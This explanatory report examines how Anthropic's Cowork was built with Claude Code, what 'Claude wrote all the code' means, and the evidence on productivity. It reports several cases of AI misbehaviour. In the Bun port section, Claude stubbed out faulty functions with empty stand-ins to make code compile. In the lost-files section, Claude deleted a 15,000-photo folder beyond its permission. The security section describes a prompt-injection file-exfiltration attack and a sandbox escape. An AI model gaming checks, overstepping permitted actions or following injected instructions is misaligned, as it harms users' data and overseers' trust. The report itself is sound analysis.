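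The team also tested Cowork by using it. Rieseberg said that within the first week of development he caught himself using it for coding, which was not its purpose. He had been going through an internal tool that collects crash reports, picking out bugs that looked fixable and telling Claude to fix each one. Then he asked himself why he was doing the picking. In the routine he described in March, Cowork reads the bug list every morning, separates fixable bugs from operating system faults, writes a prompt for each fixable bug and starts a separate Claude Code session to work on it, while Rieseberg goes to his next meeting. Cowork had taken over some of the task-setting that he described in his January post as the developers' job. It is unclear how much of this routine existed before the launch.

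### Building all the candidates

Rieseberg said that Anthropic has moved away from writing a memo before building something. The approach now, he said, is "let's build all the candidates very quickly" and then pick the best. A team torn between two technologies can build the product with both, try the versions on a small focus group and keep the one that works better. He thought this was quite different from how his colleagues had worked even a year earlier.

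Claude can make building several designs faster than researching and specifying one. Suppose a team has three designs for a screen, and each would take 15 working days to build by hand. Building all three would take 45 days. Spending five days on interviews and a written specification, then building only the most promising design, would take 20. In that case the specification is worth writing, even if it sometimes leads the team to the wrong choice. If Claude can build each design in a day, all three take three days, which is less than the interviews and specification would take, and users can try real screens instead of reacting to a description. Rieseberg called the old method of interviewing customers "very low bandwidth".

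One of the Latent Space hosts said he had started a desktop app, run into technical trouble and had a model rebuild all of it in Swift, a different programming language. He added that he wasn't reviewing the code anyway. His co-host replied that complex software still needs someone with a view of its architecture.

Building every candidate works less well when a short trial can't show which one is better. Five testers can find out in an afternoon that a progress panel is confusing, but they are unlikely to discover that an attacker could escape from a virtual machine. People also need time to compare the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that staff with very capable models were producing far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue.

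Rieseberg was describing a general practice, and he didn't say which parts of Cowork had rival versions during the January sprint. The team had less need to build rival versions then, because it could choose among prototypes colleagues had made over the previous year and a half.

Teams still need written instructions when agents write the code. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) describes a small Microsoft team that began a similar office agent in January 2026 and also had agents write most of the code. Its engineers responded by writing clearer specifications. This is compatible with Rieseberg's approach, because he was talking about documents that help people decide what to build, while Microsoft's engineers wrote specifications to tell agents what to do after that decision. Rieseberg's team had to write instructions for Claude Code too, even if it was only a paragraph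 typed into the tool.

### Cherny's pull requests

In late January 2026, Boris Cherny wrote on X that he had shipped 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that, each "100% written by Claude". He also said in the post that he no longer made even small edits by hand (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

Cherny posted these figures roughly two weeks after Cowork's launch and didn't say which product the changes were for, so they aren't evidence about Cowork. They do show how much one experienced person could get done with the same tool in the same month. Over an eight-hour day, 27 pull requests is about one every 18 minutes. That pace leaves little time to read any of them closely and suggests that several instances of Claude Code were working at once.

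OpenAI's *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a product that a few engineers built over five months without writing any code by hand, averaging about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Cherny's lower figure is six times that, though he reported only two days and OpenAI averaged over months. On October 21, 2026, nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 pull requests, or about 135 each, according to Brekelmans. But a pull request can be one line or ten thousand, so these counts reflect how teams divide up their work more than how much they finish.

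### Amdahl's law

When coding gets faster, a project speeds up by less than the coding does, because the other work takes as long as before. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the size of the effect. Let the whole job originally take 1 unit of time, and let *p* be the share of it that can run *s* times faster. That share shrinks to *p*/*s*. The rest, 1 − *p*, stays the same. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speedup of the whole job:

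speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose 60% of a project is work Claude can do ten times faster, so *p* = 0.6 and *s* = 10. The new time is 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original, and the speedup is about 2.2. If Claude worked a hundred times faster, the speedup would rise only to about 2.5. Even instant coding could not raise it above 2.5, because the other 40% of the project would take just as long.

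Cherny's own experience gives a rough value for *p*. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he said that typing code used to take up maybe 50% of his day. He spent the rest talking to users, coming up with ideas, debugging and planning. If Claude sped up only the typing, he could at most double his output. But Rieseberg's team also had Claude instances fix bugs and research solutions, so Claude could probably speed up more of the work on Cowork than just the typing.

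Reuse shortens a project in a different way, by removing work before anyone starts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a product like Cowork would take 50 working days to build from nothing, and that 60% of it already exists. That leaves 20 days of work. If the coding share and the speed are the same as before, those 20 days shrink to 20 × 0.46, or about 9. (The two 60% figures are unrelated. One is the part of the product that already exists, and the other is the part of the remaining work that Claude can speed up.)

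| | Without a coding agent | With Claude, *p* = 0.6 and *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing already built | 50 days | 23 days |
| 60% already built | 20 days | About 9 days |

In the example above, reuse and Claude together make the project more than five times faster, but neither alone brings it close to a week and a half. The numbers were chosen to land near Cowork's real build time, so they can't show how much each contributed in practice. Other numbers fit just as well. For example, if 80% of the product already existed, the remaining work would take ten days without a coding agent.

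The remaining work may also be harder to speed up than the work the team avoided through reuse, because the Cowork team inherited mostly code and still had many product decisions to make. If Claude could speed up only half of the remaining 20 days of work, the build would take 11 days instead of 9.

### Who reviewed the code

Rieseberg's list of what the instances did includes features, bugs and research, but not code review. He doesn't say in the post whether a person read each change before the team merged it, whether other instances checked it, or who approved the code that confines Claude to its virtual machine. The developers must have looked at results to steer the instances. But they could see that a button worked without reading the code behind it, and careful reading would have taken much of a ten-day schedule.

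In June, Anthropic wrote that an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. The same month, Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*, reported that Cherny described a team of Claude instances with different personas that review pull requests together. A human still approves the change. The Cowork team may not have had the same system in January, since both accounts describe it as a response to a problem that grew as Claude wrote more code.

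Anthropic says human review became a new bottleneck as staff across the company began to push more code. It calls this a sign of Amdahl's law. In the example with *p* = 0.6, people's work grows from 40% of the project to 87% because the coding has shrunk. The review bottleneck gets worse than the formula implies, because the formula assumes a fixed amount of work and a team with a fast coding agent usually produces more code to review. Cherny said the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing it, and then to keeping it secure and easy to maintain.

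It is hard to say how well Claude's reviews replace human ones. Cherny said the team of Claude instances catches "pretty much every bug", but when Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That result is more useful than Cherny's estimate because Anthropic knew which bugs the reviewer was supposed to find. However, all of those bugs had got past the company's engineers, so the tool may well catch a larger share of ordinary mistakes.

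### The Bun port

Two later projects have much fuller public records. The first is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and that Claude Code depends on. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, mainly to get rid of recurring memory bugs. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the original at 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

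Sumner made two large decisions at the start. He would translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, and the new code would follow the old code as closely as possible. The work then went through these stages:

1. **Planning.** Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide.
2. **A trial.** Claude translated three of the 1,448 files so that Sumner could check the method.
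3. **Translation.** About 64 instances worked at once. For each piece of code, one instance wrote it, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of it worked.
4. **Compiling.** The compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, reported about 16,000 errors. The instances divided them up.
5. **Testing.** The instances fixed failures until Bun's whole test suite passed on all six platforms.

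Sumner showed the reviewing instances only the proposed change, without the writer's reasoning, and told them to assume the change was wrong, because he had found that an instance that has written code is biased toward getting it accepted, much as a person is.

When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions instead of the code. About two minutes into the full translation, instances sharing the same files began to undo one another's work, so he had Claude ban the commands responsible. Later, when he told Claude to get everything to compile, it replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and he fixed that by changing the instructions again. He also read a lot of the old and new code side by side and checked that the tests were really running before he merged the result.

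The computing would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Finishing in 11 days instead is a speedup of about 33 times, which by Amdahl's law is possible only if Claude can speed up at least 97% of the work. His estimate is rough, but such a high percentage makes sense for a translation, because the old program already defines almost everything the new one should do.

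Accounts of the port differ. Lichtenberg reported that Cherny said it took six days, and that Sumner used Claude Opus 4.8. Sumner's account is more reliable because he published an hourly record of the commits, which covers 11 days. He says he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Both models are newer than Opus 4.5, which the Cowork team had. Lichtenberg also cautions against treating the port as typical, since Sumner created Bun and knows it better than anyone. Willison (2026) likewise admired the port as "extremely sophisticated" engineering, which involves more than giving Claude a task and waiting for the result.

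### GitHub's rebuild

In the second project, GitHub rewrote in Rust the TypeScript software that runs its Copilot agent. Like Claude Code, this software is a harness. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, led the work. He wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. Computing cost around $120,000, and Toub spent roughly three weeks of his own time on it. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

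Unlike Sumner, GitHub replaced one component at a time while the product stayed in use, putting out 135 releases along the way. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, an average of more than 6,000 lines each. At his January rate, Cherny would have reached 128 pull requests in about five days, so his were probably far smaller.

GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the links that let other programs use the new version. Still, no human read all 800,000 lines, and GitHub relied on automated tests for much of the checking, as Sumner had.

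### Copying a program and designing one

Both ports had an existing program to match. Engineer's Codex argues that this makes rewrites especially well suited to agents, because the old program serves as the specification and anyone can check the new one against it. A new product has no such standard for how its screens should feel or whether it needs a particular feature.

Mistakes can still happen when there is an old program to match. The Bun port introduced 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and then broke, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that ran in every version of the Zig program was skipped in the released version of the Rust one, which sometimes broke a feature that reloads web pages during development. Bun's tests, with more than a million checks, had missed it. Cowork's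 developers had no old version of Cowork to test against.

| Build | Time | People | Lines of code | Computing cost | Existing program to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork | About a week and a half | A small team | Not given | Not given | No |
| Bun port | 11 days | One supervising engineer | About 535,000 in the original | About $165,000 | Yes |
| GitHub's rebuild | About three and a half months | One lead engineer and a team | More than 800,000 | About $120,000 | Yes |
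| Microsoft's Copilot Cowork | About four and a half months | A small team | Not given | Not given | No |
| OpenAI's product | Five months | Three engineers, later seven | About 1 million | Not given | No |

The last two projects are closer to Cowork because both teams had to decide what to make. Both started with no code and took months, even though agents did most or all of the coding. Cowork's team already had most of the parts and released only a research preview, while Microsoft's team took four and a half months to reach a worldwide general release.

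## What it means that Claude wrote all the code

Boris Cherny was answering a question about who produced the code when he said that Claude Code had written all of Cowork. He did not say in that answer whether Claude also decided what the code should do, whether anybody checked it, or whether all of the finished product was new.

Changing one line of code can involve finding the cause of a problem, choosing a fix, making the edit and checking it. Suppose a developer notices that an app times out too soon on slow connections and tells Claude to raise the limit from 30 seconds to 60. Claude finds the file and changes the number. If the developer says only that people with slow connections are complaining, Claude has to find the cause and might settle on 60 seconds itself. The edited line would be the same and count as Claude's either way, but Claude would have done far more of the thinking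 in the second case. The line also doesn't show whether a person, a test or nobody checked it. In Felix Rieseberg's account, people settled the architecture while Claude added features and fixed bugs, which could have involved both kinds of instruction.

A high share of Claude-written code can also involve a lot of human correction, because code that Claude rewrites after a correction still counts as Claude's. Anthropic had a Claude model judge whether Claude Code sessions at the company clearly succeeded without the user having to step in. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which implies a rate of roughly 26% in November 2025, shortly before the Cowork build. The figure is rough because the judge was an AI and the mix of tasks changes over time. Much of the work on Cowork was presumably more routine, but staff who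 gave Claude an open-ended problem that winter probably had to correct it more often than not.

A high share of code written by Claude also didn't mean the code was good. According to the same paper, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025, but roughly as good by mid-2026. The Cowork team was working between those dates, in the first days of January 2026.

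### New code and shipped code

Claude's share of the code also depends on which code is counted. Suppose a product ships with 200,000 lines, 180,000 taken from older products and 20,000 new. Claude wrote 19,000 of the new lines and people wrote 1,000. Claude's work on this product then makes up 95% of the new code and 9.5% of what ships. Neither percentage shows who made the decisions. The 1,000 lines that people wrote could be minor settings or the code that stops an agent from deleting the wrong files.

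The 9.5% leaves out anything Claude wrote for the older products. If Claude had also written 90% of those 180,000 lines, its share of the shipped product would be 90.5%. Much of the older code was Claude Code, and Claude had written about 90% of that by January 2026, according to Nolan. So people hadn't necessarily written most of the code that Cowork reused. But Cowork also downloads a Linux system, which has many millions of lines, written largely by people over several decades. If that counted as part of the product, Claude's share would be tiny.

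Cherny can only have meant the code that the team added for Cowork. Anthropic hasn't said how many lines that was.

### Anthropic's figures for its own code

Anthropic's staff have given several figures for the share of the company's code that Claude writes, and the figures measure different things. Most of the early ones are in Nolan's article of 29 January 2026. Cherny said that Claude had written 100% of his code for more than two months, and "pretty much 100%" of the code in the rest of the company. A spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90%.

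Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, an undated post announcing a tool for customers, gives the same range, but there the company says its teams write this code "with Claude Code assistance". This is a weaker claim, because a person can write code with assistance and still write much of it themselves.

In June, Anthropic published a more carefully defined figure. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code was released in February 2025. Anthropic's August risk report was vaguer. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes it as saying Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged production code, which is the code that runs the company's products and services.

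| Code counted | Claude's share | Date | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code for Cowork | "All of it", or "pretty much" all | January 2026 | Cherny |
| Cherny's own code | 100% | January 2026 | Cherny |
| Code across Anthropic | "Pretty much 100%" | January 2026 | Cherny |
| Code across Anthropic | 70% to 90% | January 2026 | A spokesperson |
| Claude Code | About 90% | January 2026 | Nolan, probably from the spokesperson |
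| Code across Anthropic, including scripts and experiments | 90% or more | Not given | Anthropic's leaders |
| Code merged to production | More than 80% | May 2026 | Anthropic's June paper |

Claude can write 100% of one person's code while writing 80% of the company's. If half of the company's code came from people who had stopped writing any by hand, Claude would need to write only 60% of the other half to reach 80% overall. Cherny's figure for the company is harder to reconcile with the spokesperson's. He may have been counting short scripts and experiments, which people are especially likely to leave to Claude, or he may have been rounding up.

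Figures from elsewhere are much lower, but they are not directly comparable. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, and Salesforce has given a similar number. A study in *Science* estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) in the American Python code it examined on GitHub. Nolan cites all three, but Microsoft's figure was nine months old by then, and the *Science* estimate covers only Python functions.

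### How Anthropic decides which lines are Claude's

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had already argued that if Anthropic considers the 90% figure important, it should publish the figure somewhere more formal and specify how it measured the share and what it counted.

According to a footnote in Anthropic's June paper, the figure of more than 80% is the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude, while its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also cover scripts and experimental code. Anthropic says its figure is also low because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and because the lines not attributed to Claude include some that no person wrote by hand, such as code that ordinary software generates automatically.

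Suppose engineers merge 1,000 lines, and the system attributes 820 of them to Claude. Of the other 180, Claude wrote 50, conventional software generated 60 and people typed 70. The published share would be 82%, but Claude's actual share would be 87%, or 93% excluding the generated lines. In this hypothetical, the company and its leaders would both be giving honest figures. But Anthropic has not published a breakdown of the lines it can't attribute, so people may have written most of them.

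The company describes a method of this kind in more detail for its customers. Anthropic's documentation explains how the customer tool handles a merged pull request:

1. It takes the lines that the pull request added.
2. It looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after it.
3. It compares the added lines with what Claude wrote in those sessions, ignoring differences in things like spacing and capital letters.
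4. It counts the matching lines as written with Claude Code.

The tool skips very short lines and many kinds of generated files. If a developer has changed Claude's code by more than 20%, the tool does not credit it to Claude. Anthropic says it deliberately underestimates Claude's contribution with these rules. It does not say whether it applies the same rules to its own code. At least one may differ, because the total behind the 80% figure includes generated code.

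The same tool also reports the percentage of pull requests that involved Claude Code, and it counts any pull request with at least one line written by Claude Code. If Claude wrote one line in each of ten 100-line pull requests, the dashboard would show Claude Code in 100% of the pull requests and 1% of the lines. A reader who sees "100%" needs to know whether it refers to pull requests or lines.

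### Why code share is not productivity

Claude can go from writing none of a team's code to writing all of it without the team getting any faster. If a developer needs an hour to write a feature by hand, and also needs an hour to describe it to Claude, wait for the result and have the mistakes fixed, then the developer is no more productive with Claude, even though Claude writes every line. The share of code Claude writes also can't rise above 100%. It had already reached that level for Cherny by late 2025, so you can't tell from that share whether later models have helped him more.

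Anthropic's own numbers illustrate the gap. In the post that gives the 70% to 90% range, the company reports that pull requests merged per engineer per day rose by 67% as use of Claude Code spread. If Claude had simply taken over 80% of the engineers' work, they could have done five times as much in the same time. Anthropic calls pull requests an incomplete measure, but says they track what engineering teams care about fairly closely.

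A much larger study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), suggests that AI coding tools made coding more productive, but that companies' software output did not rise to match. The study examined 300 million records of work at 718 companies, including code changes and calendar events, and estimated the tools' effect by comparing companies that adopted them at different times. With agents, the cause was code review, which took longer, drew more comments and required revisions to a larger share of changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* likewise reports on research in which developers with AI wrote much more code without a matching increase in new software released.

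### Eight times as many lines

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic is not consistent about the starting point. The introduction to the same paper also gives a factor of eight, but compares the present with 2021–2025. The two comparisons should give different numbers, because Anthropic says that output per engineer was flat through 2024 and began to climb in 2025. For example, if output was 100 lines a day from 2021 to 2024, 200 in 2025 and 800 in the spring of 2026, the increase would be eightfold from 2024 but about 6.7-fold from the five-year average. The difference isn't large, and "2021–2025" may just be a loose way of saying "until the start of 2025", but the comparison with 2024 is safer to quote.

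Anthropic says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines measure quantity and not quality. To use invented numbers again, suppose Claude takes 1.5 times as many lines as a person would to build the same feature. Adjusting for that reduces the eightfold rise to about 5.3. If a third of the remaining code is for things nobody would have bothered to write by hand, the figure falls to about 3.6. That extra code may be worth having, but it would be wrong to value it as highly as the work engineers were already choosing to do. These figures also cover only coding, which Cherny said used to take up about half of his day.

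In one example of such extra work, in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold in Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic lists this among the jobs that would not have happened without Claude, so it did not save anyone four years of work. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar point in its analysis of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Without AI, engineers would build less or build differently, so the time they would need to reproduce AI-assisted work is an upper limit on the time they saved.

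### What Anthropic's staff estimated

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded jobs like the 800 fixes.

The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because some respondents may not have considered the question carefully. It also cites research by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and effects of AI systems, as evidence that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

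In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already written that the report's staff survey was weak evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. The March poll had many more respondents, but they were still estimating how their work would have gone without a tool that most of them presumably used every day.

The fourfold estimate also does not apply to Cowork, because its team had Opus 4.5, an older model than Mythos Preview, and the poll covered research staff rather than product developers.

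### What METR has measured

The research on overestimation began with a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers thought AI had made them faster, and on average they overestimated its effect by 40 percentage points.

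The slowdown finding is now out of date. The tools were much weaker than the ones Anthropic had in January 2026, and METR (2026) itself says developers have probably become faster with AI since the trial. The gap between what people believed and what happened may have lasted longer, because it depends on people's judgment as well as the tools, but the evidence for it is a single trial with 16 people.

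Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits in 4% less. In both groups, the margin of error included no effect.

METR considers even these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Such a task would have shown a tenfold speedup, so leaving it out makes AI look less useful than it is. METR therefore thinks the true effect was probably larger than the one it measured.

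METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median gain on METR's three measures of value was 1.4 to 2 times.

METR gives an example of how a large speedup can add little value. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works at the usual speed for the rest of the week. The week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks without AI (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), so by that measure the researcher is 3.9 times as fast. But if the website doesn't matter much, the week was hardly more valuable than before. In a separate analysis of Claude Code sessions, METR (2026) also treats the time people save on tasks they do with AI as a soft upper limit on their real productivity gain.

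Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people reported a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the measures. METR looked at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have been better informed or may have overcorrected.

METR's newest result doesn't use self-reports. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, METR asked every participant to speed up a program for fine-tuning (further training) an AI model. It randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, participants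 couldn't withhold the tasks that suit AI best.

It was a pilot with no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps in total. But it suggests that the benefit of AI can change a lot from one model to a later one. That is a reason not to apply either the 2025 slowdown or Anthropic's figures from later in 2026 to Cowork.

### How far the Cowork claim goes

The claim that Claude wrote all or nearly all of Cowork's new code is credible. Cowork was a new project, and its developers were using Claude Code at a company where the tool already helped write most of the code. The company-wide share was 70% to 90%, so some teams must have been well above the average, and a team making a companion to Claude Code was probably one of them. Claude had also written 100% of Cherny's code since late November 2025, so it wrote any code he may have contributed to Cowork.

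The main reason to doubt the claim is that Cherny tends to give the highest figure. He said Claude wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code when its spokesperson said 70% to 90%, and the figure for Claude Code, his own product, was about 90%. If he overstated the figure for Cowork by as much, people may have written a tenth of the new code or more. "All of it" would then be wrong, but Claude would still have written most of it.

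The claim doesn't show how much faster Claude made the team. Even if Claude wrote exactly 100% of the code, the speedup could have been small or very large.

Anthropic could probably determine easily how much of Cowork's code Claude wrote. It already has a system for attributing merged lines to Claude, and could apply it to the Cowork pull requests from about 2 to 12 January. That would give the total number of new lines and the percentage attributed to Claude, but the company has not published these figures.

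## How the product fared after release

Cowork's first reviewers liked the idea more than the execution. Two testers at Every, which had access a few hours before the public, both rated the concept green and the execution yellow on a traffic-light scale. One of them, Kieran Klaassen, called the interface "janky" but knew of no other company attempting the same thing. Cowork couldn't finish one of the five realistic tasks that Every's testers tried. Every advised anyone who needed a polished product to wait a few weeks.

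The other tester, Dan Shipper, the head of Every, also gave Axios a few complaints. Cowork worked in only one folder at a time, ran only in the desktop app and had a slightly confusing interface. Because of the folder limit, someone with receipts in one folder and a blank expense form in another would have had to move files before starting. Shipper called the product "a work in progress", and Axios treated his complaints as feature requests.

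Willison thought Cowork was "a really smart product" because it opened up Claude Code to people who would otherwise never have used it. He hit a bug that kept him from closing the right-hand panel, so a web page that Claude had made for him was squeezed into a thin column. He expected Anthropic to fix that quickly and was much more worried about security.

AI Central's *Cowork: Claude Code for Everyone Else?* (2026), a newsletter article from late January, reports that Claire Vo, the founder of the software company ChatPRD, found Cowork's results acceptable. But she thought it showed beginners too much of its inner workings and gave experts too little flexibility. Experts could use Claude Code instead. The article also lists features that didn't yet work in Cowork, including shared chats and Projects, which keep related chats and files together.

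Most of these complaints are about things the team had left out or not yet polished, as expected with a ten-day deadline. The product was meant for office workers, but the reviewers were experienced AI users, who could forgive a rough product more easily.

### The file-theft flaw

Two days after the launch, a security firm showed that a document with hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's files to a stranger. In this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.

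The virtual machine's network filter blocked almost every address, but it had to allow Anthropic's because Cowork can't work without it. Other Anthropic customers can also store files at that address. In the demonstration described in PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the filter therefore let the stolen file through to the attacker's account. Cowork never asked the user to approve the transfer.

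PromptArmor ran its main demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model than Opus 4.5. A similar attack worked on Opus 4.5 in a separate test, though that model is more resistant. These demonstrations don't show how often such an attack would succeed. Anthropic has published figures for a later model, Opus 4.7. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time when attackers could adapt and try 100 times. If the lower rate held in practice, an attacker who got a malicious file to 10,000 users would still succeed about ten times.

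The flaw was older than Cowork. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had reported it in October 2025, but accounts differ on which product he found it in. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) and Apostol's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026) both name Claude Code, while PromptArmor names the ordinary Claude chat. PromptArmor is probably right, because SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* places the flaw in Claude's Code Interpreter, the tool that runs small programs for the chat product. The similarity between the names "Code Interpreter" and "Claude Code" would explain the confusion.

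According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic responded to Rehberger by accepting such flaws as reportable and urging users to watch what Claude was doing or switch off its network access. PromptArmor says the company acknowledged the problem but didn't fix it.

When Cowork launched, Anthropic's help page told users to keep sensitive files away from Claude and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison thought it unfair to ask this of people who don't program. PromptArmor agreed, and pointed out that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organize their desktops, where many presumably keep sensitive files.

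Apostol reported that Anthropic had confirmed by 16 January that it planned to update the virtual machine. Anthropic's account of the repair, published in May, describes a checkpoint inside the machine that lets through only requests carrying that session's credential. The checkpoint now blocks requests that use an attacker's account.

Anthropic admitted that it had thought of the filter's list as a set of safe destinations, when each entry gave permission to use everything available at that address. InfoQ (2026) draws the same lesson for anyone who relies on such lists. Willison, who often complains that companies don't document their security barriers, called the post "fantastic" on his blog in May 2026.

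Cowork's security problems continued after the repair. OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026) records a July report that a flaw let Claude escape the virtual machine and reach passwords and other sensitive files, exposing about 500,000 users before Anthropic dealt with it.

### Lost files

Nolan reported the other early failure on 24 January. A user had accidentally lost files, and Anthropic had since added deletion protection to Cowork. She didn't say whether the user gave a bad instruction or Claude misunderstood a good one. Anthropic says that with the protection on, Cowork can't permanently delete anything until the user selects "Allow" in a permission prompt.

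Two weeks after Nolan's report, a venture capitalist named Nick Davidov said Cowork had deleted about 15 years of family photos. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* dates the event to 7 February. Davidov had asked Cowork to organize his wife's desktop, a task much like the first exercise in Anthropic's tutorial, and had given it permission to delete temporary Office files. NDTV reported that Claude instead deleted a folder of more than 15,000 photos with a command that bypassed the Mac's Trash. Apple's support staff helped him recover the photos through iCloud.

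The story comes from Davidov's own account, and it is unclear whether he saw the new prompt. He may have clicked "Allow" thinking he was approving the removal of temporary files. A prompt can prevent that mistake only if it clearly identifies the files to be deleted and the user reads it. Anthropic's data from Claude Code had already shown that people approve nearly every request they see.

A firmer safeguard is to make deletion impossible. In its May post, Anthropic says Cowork can attach a folder with one of three levels of access: read only, read and change, or read and change without deleting. The last setting would have saved the photos without requiring anyone to judge a command. It would also have stopped Claude from deleting the temporary files, which was part of the job.

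### Whether AI-written code was to blame

The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* noted that Claude Code had written Cowork in a week and a half and questioned whether security had received enough attention during such rapid development.

The deadline is a more likely cause of the failure than the use of AI to write the code. The network filter followed its rules, but the rules allowed traffic they should have blocked. The same rules would have left the same hole if a person had written the filter. Anthropic says its custom filter failed while the older, widely used security software around it held up, but it hasn't said who wrote the filter or whether it was written during the ten days.

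The lost photos are even weaker evidence about AI-written code. According to Davidov, Claude picked the wrong folder while using Cowork, and the same model could have made the same mistake in a program written entirely by people. Cowork launched without a deletion prompt, but that was a product decision. Anthropic's launch post warned that Claude could delete files, so the company knew about the risk when it released the preview.

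With another month, the team might have added the prompt and closed the hole in the filter before anyone outside the company used Cowork. But the short schedule doesn't fully explain the hole, because Rehberger had reported the problem in October and, if PromptArmor is right, Anthropic left it unfixed for more than two months in the chat product, which had no such deadline. The company seems to have considered the problem less urgent than it turned out to be.

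Some faults in Claude Code look more like ordinary programming mistakes, the kind people make too. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust it. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project's settings file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and that file could contain a command from an attacker. Claude had written about 90% of Claude Code by then, so it may well have written the faulty lines, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did.

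Even a list of bugs by author wouldn't show on its own whether Claude's code was buggier than people's. If Claude wrote 80% of a company's code and introduced bugs at the same rate as people, about 80% of the bugs would be in its code. A fair test would compare bugs per thousand lines in similar work by Claude and by people. Anthropic could probably run that test, but it hasn't published one.

The closest substitute is the opinion of Anthropic's staff, many of whom thought just before the Cowork build that Claude's code was still worse than human code. Anthropic makes this comparison while discussing whether another engineer can understand the code and build on it. It is more confident about the separate question of whether the code works, because staff had been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less often for a year.

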